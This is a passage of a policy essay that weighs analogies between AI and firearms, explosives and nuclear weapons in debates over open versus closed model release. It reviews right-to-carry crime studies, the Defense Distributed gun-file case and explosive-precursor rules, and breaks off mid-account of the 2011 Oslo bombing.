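# Comparing AI with firearms, explosives and nuclear weapons in arguments about access

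## What the comparisons are meant to show

People who disagree about who should have access to powerful artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with older technologies. Many countries let civilians own guns under licence, and shops sell chemicals that a determined buyer could turn into explosives, but no country lets a private citizen keep a nuclear warhead. Wide ownership of AI looks ordinary if AI is more like a gun and reckless if it is more like a warhead. This matters because the companies that build AI systems must decide whether to publish them, rent them out under supervision or withhold them, and governments must decide whether to leave that choice to the companies.

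A short version of the argument appeared on X over a weekend in March 2024. Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, complaining among other things that it no longer made its work open-source. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, defended the company, and Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the rival firm Andreessen Horowitz, accused him of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla replied by asking whether Andreessen would "open source the manhattan project", the wartime programme that built the American atomic bomb (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). Khosla added that AI mattered even more for national security because the United States was in a "tech economic war" with China.

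Andreessen used the comparison with nuclear weapons to argue against restricting AI. If AI in 2024 was where atomic technology was in 1943, then AI laboratories needed security vetting, internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. They had nothing of the kind, and Andreessen supposed that China was downloading their research every night. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reported the "obvious" conclusion he drew from this premise, which was to nationalise OpenAI at once. But Andreessen wrote that every part of this was absurd because "AI isn't nukes, it's math", and that companies of any size, independent developers and open-source communities should be free to pursue it.

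A reduction to absurdity works only on people who find the result absurd, and Khosla accepted much of it. He agreed that the government should provide and require protection for the most advanced AI. That December, he told an interviewer that he had lobbied for a ban on open-sourcing state-of-the-art models (Joaquin, 2024, *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*). Andreessen's own comparison, made in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, was with computer security, where one school hides a program's source code so that attackers cannot search it for flaws. Andreessen sided with the other school, saying "it is really hard to do security without open source" (quoted in New Savanna, 2024, *Andreessen on Open Source AI*).

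### The form of the argument

Khosla and Andreessen reason in the same way. Each argues that AI shares certain features with another technology, that society restricts that technology or leaves it free, and that society should therefore do the same with AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general pattern, in which a source S resembles a target T in known respects, S has some further feature Q, and therefore T has Q too, or something like it. The premises give the conclusion some support but do not guarantee it.

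How much an analogy supports a conclusion depends on whether the likenesses bear on that conclusion, so counting the likenesses and subtracting the differences doesn't measure the support. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a counterexample to this kind of counting. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments: each thing bears the relation to itself, if A bears it to B then B bears it to A, and if A bears it to B and B to C then A bears it to C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer from the shared rules that congruent line segments do too.

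Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, distinguished two kinds of relation that such an argument needs. Horizontal relations are the similarities between source and target. Vertical relations, within each of them, connect the shared features to the feature in dispute. Hesse was writing about science, so her vertical relations were causes. In a policy argument, the vertical relation is a reason, based on some feature of guns or warheads, that justifies the way the law treats them.

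In law, whether two cases are analogous depends on the justification for the earlier decision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. The entry gives the example of knives, which are like guns if the issue is weapons and like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. British cases show how this works. In 1932 the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill from the dead snail inside, because the maker could foresee the harm and the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to fall. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, since he could examine the crane and knew about its faults. A crane looks much more like a lift than a lift looks like a bottle of ginger beer,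 but the courts relied on the reason for the 1932 decision rather than on physical resemblance.

The same analysis applies to Khosla's question about the Manhattan Project, which was secret in order to keep a weapon from wartime enemies. That reason applies to an AI model only if publishing it would give a rival state something important that it lacked and could not soon make for itself. That may be true of a given model, but it is a claim about AI and China that mentioning the Manhattan Project does not establish. Private citizens may not own atomic bombs for a different reason, which is that a single owner could destroy a city. A model might be harmless in the hands of every citizen and still help a rival army, or the other way round.

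The argument "It's math" has the same flaw. Much of bomb design is also math, and nobody thinks that settles who should have the blueprints. The argument is stronger if it means that a model needs no rare ore and costs nothing to copy, but that affects whether a restriction would work, not how dangerous the model is.

An opponent can also agree that AI is like a gun but reject current gun policy as a model. Someone who thinks American gun law is far too lax will not be reassured by the comparison. An argument from firearms therefore persuades only people who already accept the firearms policy it starts from.

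Some people compare AI with an older technology without wanting to copy its rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, and finds that they use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what failed, and to open radical proposals to discussion. When the aim is to learn what failed, finding a difference between the technologies can be as useful as finding a similarity. For example, it would help to know if inspection methods for nuclear material would not work on software. This is a sound defence of scholars looking for lessons, but a weaker one of Khosla, who wanted the comparison to decide a policy.

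### Dozens of likenesses, each with a policy attached

Guns and bombs are a small share of the things AI is compared to, and the comparison a person chooses often largely determines the policy they choose. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) collects 55 analogies, from brains and aliens to electricity, steroids and environmental pollution, and lists what each one brings to a policymaker's attention. Calling AI a "field of science" favours openness and data sharing, while calling it a "weapon" draws attention to proliferation, traceability and terrorism. "Critical strategic asset", the heading that includes nuclear weapons, highlights races between states, and "the new electricity" highlights who gains and loses across the economy.

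Comparisons have a real but limited effect on opinion. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned more towards law and order, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures. Most people in both groups still favoured law and order.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) shows how writing about AI moves from a likeness to a policy. It starts from AI's resemblance to nuclear technology, in consequences if not in physics, and arrives at outside audits, incident reporting and export controls. Aviation also has incident reporting, so a writer who started with aircraft could have reached that proposal too. Export controls, by contrast, rely on the idea of a dangerous thing that must not cross a border. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls this habit an "analogy trap" and proposes treating AI systems as actors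 in society, but that is also a comparison and brings its own policies.

### What there is to give or withhold

All the technologies in this argument are dual-use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, but AI is unusually so. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) called it dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". A program that searches software for weaknesses can help both attackers and defenders, and a drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives.

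The dispute is mostly about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. A system that only reads X-rays raises few of the questions that follow. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) adds that general-purpose systems are large, learn from vast amounts of unlabelled data and serve as a base on which others build. The most capable of them are called "frontier AI".

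Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor their access or withdraw it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access.

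| Level of access | Example at first release | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, or internal only ("fully closed") | DeepMind's Gopher | Everything |
| Staged release | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months of 2019 | The timing of each step |
| Hosted on the developer's servers | Midjourney's image generator | Control over what users can do, and power to cut them off |
| Through a programming interface | OpenAI's GPT-3 | The same, with more room for outside research |
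| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Some components, such as training data; little sight of how people use the model |
| Fully open | BigScience's BLOOM | Nothing |

A developer can move from hosting a model to publishing it, but cannot recall the copies once people have them. Developers do not always choose when a model's weights become public. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release began. Users who have the weights can also disable safety controls such as content filters. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

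Closed models, at the other end of the range, also have drawbacks. They leave power with a few large companies, and outsiders can examine only what those companies let them see. Solaiman treats the tension between the two ends as central to every release decision. The state issues gun licences, whereas AI developers choose which level in the table applies to their own products. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have regulators sort users instead.

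### Six questions for every case

Justifying a restriction takes more than showing that the technology is dangerous. Many constitutional courts require proportionality when a law limits a right. Here, that means the restriction must serve its aim, go no further than needed, and have drawbacks smaller than the harm it prevents. Six questions help establish the facts needed to apply this test, and they can be asked about a rifle as well as a language model.

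1. How much harm can one user do? This is where rifle and warhead lie furthest apart. For AI the answer differs from model to model, and it changes as the models improve.
2. How common and how valuable are the peaceful uses? A ban costs little when almost nobody has a lawful use for the thing, and a great deal when millions of people rely on it at work.
3. What skill and money does misuse take? A convincing fraudulent email, tailored to one victim, used to require hours of research by somebody fluent in the victim's language. Brundage and colleagues foresaw that automating the work would let more people attempt such fraud, and against more targets. What counts is the marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it.
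4. Is there a chokepoint, a scarce and detectable input through which a government can control the technology? Enriched uranium is the classic one. Advanced chips are the usual candidate for AI, but they are harder to detect than radioactive material, and a published model escapes the control, since nobody needs to train it again.
5. Can somebody withdraw access after a mistake? With a hosted model, yes. With a downloaded one, no, and the 2026 dispute over open weights turns largely on this.
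6. Does a defender gain as much from the technology as an attacker?

The first two questions concern whether a restriction is worth its drawbacks, and the fourth and fifth concern whether it would work. The answers can conflict. A technology may be dangerous enough to withhold even if there is no practical way to withhold it, in which case a ban would burden people who obey the law and have little effect on malicious people.

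The sixth question concerns the offence–defence balance, the relative ease of attack and defence, which political scientists have tried to model formally. A technology is offence-dominant if the same effort gains more for an attacker than for a defender, and defence-dominant if the reverse is true. Andreessen's comparison with computer security assumes that AI favours defenders, an assumption Maas warns against in a survey for the Institute for Law & AI. Disclosing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders, who can issue a patch, but some uses of AI exploit weaknesses in people and institutions that may be slow, expensive or impossible to fix.

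"Defence" can also mean either protection or deterrence. Protection stops an attack from doing damage, as a wall, a vaccine or a software patch does. Deterrence prevents an attack by threatening retaliation, even if the defender couldn't block it. A homeowner's gun mostly deters, and so does a nuclear arsenal. Threatening retaliation works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose, and Brundage and colleagues expected attacks with AI to be harder to trace. If they were right, giving everyone the same AI would deter attackers less than giving everyone the same gun would, however well it protected people.

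## Firearms and the argument that well-meaning users will check the malicious ones

The homeowner's gun belongs to a broader American argument that a society is safer when more of its law-abiding members are armed. The argument has four steps:

1. Criminals will get guns whatever the law says, so a ban disarms only the people who obey it.
2. People who obey the law far outnumber criminals.
3. An armed citizen can stop an attack, or scare a criminal out of attempting one.
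4. So letting law-abiding adults carry guns makes everyone safer, including those who choose not to.

The argument depends most on the third step. Even if the first two are true, the conclusion fails if armed citizens are rarely present when an attack comes, or if arming them does enough harm of its own. Supporters reason that people without guns benefit too, because a criminal who cannot tell who is carrying a concealed pistol has to worry about everyone.

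### From guns to AI

*AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, Dylan Dean's September 2023 essay in American Thinker, applies this argument to AI most directly. Dean argues that neither side in a nuclear exchange can disable the other's missiles in time, so both lose, and safety depends on a few rational actors holding all the warheads. A mass shooter, however, can be stopped by another person with a gun, so Dean concludes that spreading guns widely reduces the danger.

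Dean groups AI with guns, using a comparison with lawyers. The US Constitution guarantees a defendant a lawyer because the prosecutor knows the law and the defendant usually doesn't. Similarly, he argues, an AI model would put an ordinary person on an equal footing with an opponent who has one. He thought open models such as Llama 2 already came close to doing this, and that regulation would leave AI with a few large companies and remove the competition that keeps them in check.

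The comparison with lawyers overlooks the court's role. A defence lawyer can counter the other side's lawyer because the court gives both sides notice, time to prepare and a judge who enforces the rules. Someone whose bank account is being emptied has none of these, and an AI as capable as the attacker's is no help to a victim who doesn't know the attack has begun.

*The Authoritarian Mind*, a column in Shooting News Weekly, relies only on the first step of the argument. The campaign group ControlAI had called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every task, and for licences to develop advanced systems. The column replied that such bans fail for the same reason gun bans do. It argued that a ban might work for a while, because a large data centre is about as hard to hide as an illegal gun factory, but that computing gets cheaper and somebody will eventually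 be able to do the research in a basement. It recommends keeping AI away from dams, power plants and dangerous chemicals instead. If this is right, a ban would delay development, which could still be worthwhile if people used the time to prepare.

Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* goes further, accepting that AI is dangerous and still opposing its regulation. The gun-rights group, which also invests in start-ups, wrote it just after users regained open access to Anthropic's Fable model following a 20-day gap. People usually defend the freedom to publish software under the First Amendment, which protects speech. Open Source Defense thinks the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, fits better as technology becomes more dangerous, because it reflects the idea "that dangerous technology should be decentralized" and that the benefits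 will deal with the harms. Its main evidence is the internet, which governments left largely unregulated and which the group credits with tens of trillions of dollars in benefits to consumers.

The internet shows that a government can leave a disruptive technology mostly alone and get a good result. But societies could absorb most of the internet's harms and respond to them afterwards, and the two sides disagree about whether that will be true of AI.

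The Second Amendment also allows more restrictions than this argument suggests. Even the states with the loosest gun laws forbid felons to have guns. The Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* stopped New York from demanding a special reason before granting a carry permit, but let states keep requiring background checks and training. The same approach to AI would let most adults use powerful models and exclude some people after a check. The developer of a closed model could screen users this way, but nobody can screen the users of an open-weight model, so American gun law is a poor precedent for releasing weights without conditions.

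### Arms as a check on the state

Gun-rights advocates have another argument that doesn't depend on crime. Dean writes that a society ends in tyranny if it leaves all its guns to the state, and in "plunder" if it leaves them to criminals. On this view, privately owned guns discourage a government from abusing its citizens. Someone who holds it could accept that wider gun carrying causes more assaults and still think the protection justifies them. Crime statistics cannot refute this position, but they can help show how much harm comes with the protection.

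The AI version of the argument is about large companies as well as governments. If a few developers and officials control the best models, everyone else depends on their goodwill for a tool that people may soon need for legal advice, journalism and political organising. Open Source Defense worries more about what the companies will let the government do to their models than about what the companies will do themselves. It thinks a norm of government control over models would harm freedom more than any gun law.

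The argument that citizens need AI as a check on government supports open-weight models much more strongly than it supports access in general. A subscription to a closed model is no check on a government that can order the developer to cut the subscriber off, whereas a copy on the citizen's own computer would keep working. Cheap, supervised access for everybody could therefore satisfy someone who cares only about crime, but not someone who fears the state.

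The power that a private copy of an AI model would give its owner is harder to estimate. If rifles restrain a government, they do so by making repression dangerous for the soldiers and police who carry it out. A language model poses no such threat. It may help citizens search official records or expose a false claim, but a government with large data centres can run many more copies and use them to watch its citizens. Wide access might then increase the state's advantage. Spreading AI is therefore more plausible as a check on a company with a monopoly, which a rival product can threaten, than as a check on a state.

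### What happened when states let more people carry guns

Changes in American state gun laws provide something close to a test of the third step. In 1980 most states either refused permits to carry concealed guns or let officials decide who deserved one. Most later adopted right-to-carry laws, under which officials must give a permit to any applicant who meets fixed conditions. Because states adopted these laws in different years, researchers can compare crime in states that had adopted them with crime in states that had not.

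Lott and Mustard (1997), in *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns*, analyzed county data from 1977 to 1992 and concluded that right-to-carry laws deterred violent crime. They estimated that if the remaining states had adopted these laws in 1992, the country would have had about 1,500 fewer murders, 11,000 fewer robberies and 60,000 fewer aggravated assaults a year. They also found that criminals switched to property crimes in which they were unlikely to meet a victim, as one would expect if they feared being shot.

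Later researchers doubted that the laws had caused the difference. The data ended around the peak of the crack epidemic, which may have hit urban states with strict permit rules especially hard. If so, crime rose there for reasons unrelated to gun laws, making the right-to-carry states look better by comparison.

In 2005, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reported that it had found no credible evidence that the laws either raised or lowered violent crime. Small changes in the statistical model could reverse the result. When the committee ran Lott's model with no more than five years of data after each law, the estimated effect on murder changed from a fall to a rise. One of the 16 members, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented only on the murder finding, because most published estimates showed a fall. In *Committee Response to Wilson's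 Dissent*, the other members replied that some of these contradictory estimates had to be wrong and that nobody had a scientific way to tell which.

Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017), in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime*, used data up to 2014 and a newer method called synthetic control. For each of 33 states that adopted a right-to-carry law between 1981 and 2007, they blended other states into a stand-in whose crime rate had followed the real state's before the law. They compared the two afterwards. Ten years after adoption, violent crime was 13 to 15 percent higher in the real states than in the stand-ins. Murder was also higher, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

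The stand-ins can look strange. VerBruggen (2022) pointed out in *More Guns, Same Amount of Crime?*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, that the one for Texas was nearly 60 percent California, about a third Wisconsin and a tenth Nebraska. Moody and Marvell (2019) used a variant of the same method in *Do Right to Carry Laws Increase Violent Crime?* and found that crime fell in more states than it rose in, with no significant effect overall. Donohue's team replied that coding errors had made those estimates unreliable.

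VerBruggen also found it odd that looser gun laws appeared to raise violent crime in general but leave murder unchanged, since guns are supposed to make violence deadlier. Police count murders reliably but miss many assaults, so the figures for overall violent crime are less trustworthy. VerBruggen tried several of the newest methods and found varying effects, most of them too small to distinguish from zero, and hardly any sign that the laws reduced crime.

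The evidence against right-to-carry laws has grown stronger since VerBruggen wrote. At that time, the research organisation RAND rated the evidence that they increase violent crime as "limited". RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reported raising the rating to "supportive", its highest. The fifth and last scheduled edition of RAND's review, published in January 2026, draws on 207 studies, compared with 67 in the first (RAND, 2026). According to Napoletano's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026), the new edition finds supportive evidence that the laws increase murders as well as violent crime overall.

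Gun-rights writers object to the review's funding. In *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, Lee Williams points out that the money comes from Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of Laura and John Arnold, whom Williams calls "anti-gun billionaires". RAND discloses the funder. The funding is a reason to check how RAND chose and graded the studies, but many research teams produced those studies, and critics can read them directly.

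The head of the Crime Prevention Research Center raises a different objection in a California Insider op-ed. The center's surveys show more Americans carrying guns at a time when violent crime is falling. But crime often rises or falls across the whole country at once, whatever individual states do, and researchers compare states to remove such trends.

Twenty-nine states no longer require a permit at all. In *Guns in Public*, Susan Parker describes the newest study, published in July 2026, which covers 11 states that made this change between 2015 and 2019. In the year after the change, violent crime rose by about 7 percent and assaults with firearms by about 12 percent, while assaults with other weapons did not change significantly. One would expect this pattern if the guns were responsible. However, the 11 states are less urban than the country as a whole, and a single year of data cannot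 show how long the effect lasts.

Taken together, these studies leave little support for the claim that right-to-carry laws reduce crime. Researchers still dispute whether the laws raise it substantially or by too little to measure. The studies also cover only one kind of change, in a country where civilians already owned about 300 million guns, so they cannot show what happens when a society makes a dangerous new tool widely available, which is the decision AI developers face.

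### Why arming the well-meaning can backfire

The reasons right-to-carry laws might increase crime are more useful for thinking about AI than the size of the increase. In *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?*, Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2022) studied 65 large cities and found that violent crime rose by 20 percent after the laws took effect. Gun thefts rose by about 50 percent, since people who carry guns often leave them in cars, and the share of violent crimes that police solved fell by 9 percent. The researchers estimate that these two changes may explain at least 30 percent of the extra crime. Much of the harm may therefore come through permit holders who never commit a crime or fire a shot.

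Defensive use seems to be uncommon. Donohue, Aneja and Weber cite a five-year survey in which 99.2 percent of Americans who faced a violent crime did not use a gun to defend themselves. Other surveys give much higher figures for defensive gun use, and the National Academies committee found that the estimates differed by a factor of 20 or more. But criminals choose when and where to attack, and tend to do so in ways that leave the victim no time to respond.

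Both problems have counterparts in AI. Criminals can steal a legitimate customer's account on a closed model and use whatever abilities the developer granted that customer. Policing may also become harder. Parker found that arrests for weapons offences fell by more than 20 percent after states dropped permits. Some of the conduct had become legal, but police also struggled to tell lawful carriers from unlawful ones. If thousands of well-meaning people use AI to probe websites for weaknesses, website owners will have similar trouble identifying the probes that come before an attack.

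### What AI can do that a gun cannot

A gun protects its owner only by threatening or shooting an attacker, so the owner has to be present, alert and quick enough. AI can also protect people without confronting the attacker. A model can find a flaw in a program so that the maintainers repair it before anybody attacks, or screen out fraudulent messages while their target is asleep. A gun can also turn an argument into a killing, a risk that repairing a program does not create. In this respect, the argument for wide access is stronger for AI than for guns, and evidence that armed citizens fail to reduce crime does not refute the argument for AI.

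Guns and AI models also differ in who needs access for other people to be protected. Concealed guns are supposed to deter attackers because any stranger might have one, so many people have to carry them. When the maintainers of a popular program use an AI model to fix a flaw, they protect millions of people who have never used one, provided that those people install the fix. This is a good reason to give capable models to maintainers, hospitals and small firms, but a weaker reason to give them to everyone without checks, since most people would benefit from the fix either way.

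An attacker who uses AI is harder to trace than one who uses a gun, and risks little by failing. A hacker who chooses a well-defended company loses a little time and tries another, without the robber's risk of being killed by an armed victim.

The amount of harm one person can do also differs. A gunman can hit only people within range and has to stop when the ammunition runs out or the police arrive. Someone directing AI agents could attack thousands of organisations in one night. Even if well-meaning users greatly outnumber such attackers, they would have to defend all those organisations at once, including the ones with no security staff.

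David Wroe, a senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, used this difference to criticize wide access. *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (Wroe, 2026) responds to an essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which presented a balance of power as the basis of safety. Wroe compares the plan to giving "very big guns" to all 8.3 billion people on Earth and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad. Open Forum reprinted the article as *Balance of terror*, a phrase from the Cold War, when strategists spent careers looking for a stable arrangement between two nuclear powers. Wroe doubts that anybody can find one for billions of players, and warns that even if a balance is possible, the world might have to go through a period of "carnage" to reach it.

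Wroe calls for cautious release of AI under elected governments, so that defenders can keep pace with attackers, and does not want to keep AI from the public. Wroe also rejects the idea that the only alternative to open distribution is control by the state and one or two companies.

Wroe also cites gun deaths as proof that arming well-meaning people doesn't stop malicious ones. Those figures include suicides, which make up more than half of American gun deaths and have little to do with whether armed citizens deter criminals. The right-to-carry studies would have been better evidence, though less decisive.

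Supporters of open models can answer the main criticism with their original point that, if criminals can already download a capable model, keeping equally capable ones from everyone else leaves the criminals armed and their victims less protected. The comparison with very big guns assumes that AI can only be used to attack, but Wroe concedes that it is more than a weapon. The judicious regulators Wroe hopes for also may not exist everywhere, since many of those 8.3 billion people live under unelected governments.

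This answer is persuasive for abilities that attackers already have. It doesn't justify releasing a model with abilities well beyond any they can get, because the release would give them those abilities. A delay would let defenders use the new model first and fix the flaws it finds. Its length should depend on how soon criminals could get a similar model elsewhere. Wroe acknowledges the pressure from China, which encouraged the release of increasingly powerful open models, but sees it as a reason to negotiate with China.

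Wroe's remaining objection is that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats. Wroe argues that if the most dangerous use needs an exception, the strategy cannot be reliable for cyberattacks either. That doesn't follow, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture. Somebody could therefore consistently favour wide access for computer security and restriction for biology. But the exception does rule out the general principle that spreading a dangerous ability always makes people safer.

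### Guns that people can download

The nearest legal precedent for releasing an open-weight model is the publication of gun plans as computer files. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published plans for the Liberator, a mostly plastic single-shot pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. Within days the US State Department ordered the group to take the files down, because posting them where foreigners could download them might count as exporting weapons without a licence. Defense Distributed complied, but people had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites.

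Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the order violated its freedom of speech. It asked the courts to let it publish the files while the case continued. A federal appeals court refused in 2016, without deciding whether the files were protected speech. The majority reasoned that the group could still publish later if it waited and won, but that files published now would stay online forever even if it lost. A dissenting judge thought the majority had not taken the restriction on speech seriously enough.

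In 2018 the Trump administration settled the case and agreed to allow publication. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before it was due, although Wilson's group had already put files online. Wilson then began selling them by post to Americans, because the export rules applied only to making them available abroad. In 2021 another appeals court allowed responsibility for the files to pass to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post ready-to-print gun files openly on the internet.

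Eight years after the first takedown order, the government could stop an American company from openly offering the files worldwide. But it never removed the copies already in circulation, and it could not prevent other people from designing better guns. In 2020 a designer in Europe released plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that needs no commercially made gun parts, and rebels in Myanmar have since built and used it. Nobody knows how many shootings the restriction prevented. In the United States the number is probably small, since most people who want a gun can buy a better one. The files add more risk in countries where guns are hard to get.

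The appeals court's reasoning in 2016 is the most useful part of this history for AI. Waiting had drawbacks, but the court could end the wait at any time, whereas it could never have undone the publication. The same is true of a model whose weights have not been released, so a limited delay for testing is much easier to justify than an attempt to recall a model that is already public.

The comparison also understates how hard AI is to control, because a gun file is only a set of instructions. Whoever downloads it still needs a 3D printer, several days of work and live ammunition, and a government that cannot control the file can still control the ammunition. Somebody who downloads a model's weights has the working system and needs only a computer powerful enough to run it.

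## Explosives and the control of ingredients

Explosives law, too, controls materials more tightly than information. Mines and quarries routinely blast rock, and farmers spread a fertiliser that bombers have used to destroy buildings. Banning these materials would stop work that everyone depends on. Governments therefore license finished explosives, restrict or monitor the sale of some ingredients, and leave most writing about the subject legal. Anyone who wants to treat AI the same way has to identify its equivalent of these ingredients.

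### Licences, limits and reports

The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires a federal licence to make, import or deal in explosives, and a permit to buy them. Nobody may knowingly supply explosives to people under 21, people convicted of serious crimes, fugitives or several other groups. Sellers must record each buyer's identity and intended use, and report any theft within 24 hours. Manufacturers of plastic explosives must add a substance that detectors can pick up. When Congress set up the system in 1970, it said it did not want to put "undue or unnecessary" burdens on mining, farming and other lawful uses.

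Licensing dynamite inconveniences few people because hardly anyone outside a handful of trades needs it. Precursors, the chemicals that can be made into explosives, are harder to control because they are also used in products for farms, swimming pools and hair salons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets a concentration limit for each of the most dangerous chemicals, and above that limit the rules depend on who is buying.

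| Buyer | Access above the limit | What the seller must check |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | None | That the sale does not break the ban |
| Member of the public with a licence, in countries that offer one | Some chemicals, up to a second limit | Identity and licence at every sale, with the amount written on the licence |
| Professional user, such as a farmer | Yes | Identity, line of business, company or tax number, and intended use, repeated after a year or if an order looks unusual |

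Before granting a licence, officials must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether they have a criminal record. The regulation ended public licences for four chemicals because the public had no legitimate use for them at those strengths.

Sellers must also report suspicious purchases to the authorities within 24 hours. The European Union's warning signs include a customer who cannot explain what the chemical is for, orders an unusual amount, or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The reporting duty covers more chemicals than the ban does, and it applies to online marketplaces as well as shops. A practical advantage of reporting over banning is that an honest buyer who looks suspicious can still get the chemical, though they may have to answer a question.

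### The unfinished American rule

In April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Its main ingredient was ammonium nitrate, which is used mostly as a fertiliser but also in cold packs and in explosives for mining and construction, according to *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In December 2007, more than 12 years after the bombing, Congress ordered a programme to control the chemical's sale, and CISA is responsible for it.

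In August 2011 the government proposed a rule requiring buyers and sellers to register. Officials would check their names against a database of suspected terrorists, and sellers would have to refuse anyone without a registration number and photo identification. The rule was never made final. In February 2024 the Federal Register still listed it as proposed, and in September 2025 the Federal Register's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) put it under "Long-Term Actions", the heading for rules on which an agency expects to take no action for at least a year. Under the U.S. Code, the main prohibitions begin only six months after a final rule, so they had still not begun in September 2025, 30 years after the Oklahoma City bombing.

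*Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, a summary from the Mercatus Center, which researches regulation, reports that the government put a money value on the proposal's costs but not its benefits. Identifiable farmers and shops would bear the costs every year, while the benefit would be preventing a bombing that might never have happened anyway. Older protections can also lapse. Greenwood (2024), in *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program*, reported that the main federal security programme for chemical plants had been without legal authority for almost six months, and that one senator was holding up its renewal.

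### What the controls achieve

The US National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access* (2018) compared four ways to control chemicals that can be used to make bombs: a ban on retail sales, a licence to buy, a register of purchases, and the existing controls with more training and voluntary reporting. The committee behind the report could not determine which was best. Stricter options would keep chemicals from more bombers but would also block more lawful sales and push more bombers towards substitutes.

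Northern Ireland has required licences for certain chemicals, even for businesses, since the 1970s, according to the Northern Ireland Office's *Explosives Precursors Consultation Response* (2025). The Provisional IRA responded to controls on individual chemicals by changing its methods, and did as much damage as before. The National Academies committee therefore thought that controlling ammonium nitrate alone could not adequately reduce the threat, and listed 28 chemicals for governments to consider together. Controlling all of them would still leave gaps, because most explosives incidents in the United States involve commercial explosives, gunpowder or fireworks materials, and an attacker who cannot get any of these can use a knife or a car.

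Europe had more experience of retail controls, under an earlier regulation that took effect in September 2014. The National Academies reported that shops stocked fewer precursors and that sellers reported more suspicious purchases. In some countries licence applications fell sharply after the first year, which suggests hobbyists had found harmless alternatives. Officials said that some countries had foiled plots, but the European Commission could not yet measure the effect on terrorism. Sellers complained that they had no reliable way to tell a professional from a member of the public.

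Attackers still made explosives at home after the first regulation took effect. The European Commission lists five places where terrorists used such explosives, from Paris in 2015 to Lyon in 2019. The European Union concluded that its controls had not adequately kept precursors from criminals, and replaced them with a stricter regulation in 2019. The attacks show that determined people could get round the earlier controls, but not how many others gave up or were exposed by a shopkeeper's report.

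The American record is just as hard to interpret. The National Academies noted that, as of 2018, the United States had not suffered another bombing on the scale of Oklahoma City, although it had never finished its ammonium nitrate rule. The rule may have been unnecessary, or voluntary checks by sellers and ordinary police work may have prevented another such bombing. Large bombings are so rare that a country can go decades without one under almost any policy.

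Control is hardest where the lawful trade is huge. In 2012, according to the National Academies, insurgents in Afghanistan could meet their needs by smuggling in 0.1 percent of Pakistan's output of one fertiliser, so even a system that kept 99.9 percent of the product with lawful users would not have stopped them.

### The farmer in Oslo

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik set off a car bomb outside government offices in Oslo and then shot people at a youth camp on the island of Utøya, killing 77 people in all. Two years earlier he had founded a firm that was supposed to grow vegetables. newsinenglish.no's *Calls to regulate fertilizer after bomb* (2011) reported that a manifesto attributed to Breivik described such businesses as "a credible cover" for buying fertiliser and other materials. The supplier said it had made no checks because anyone could buy these products, and the order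 was a normal size for a commercial customer.

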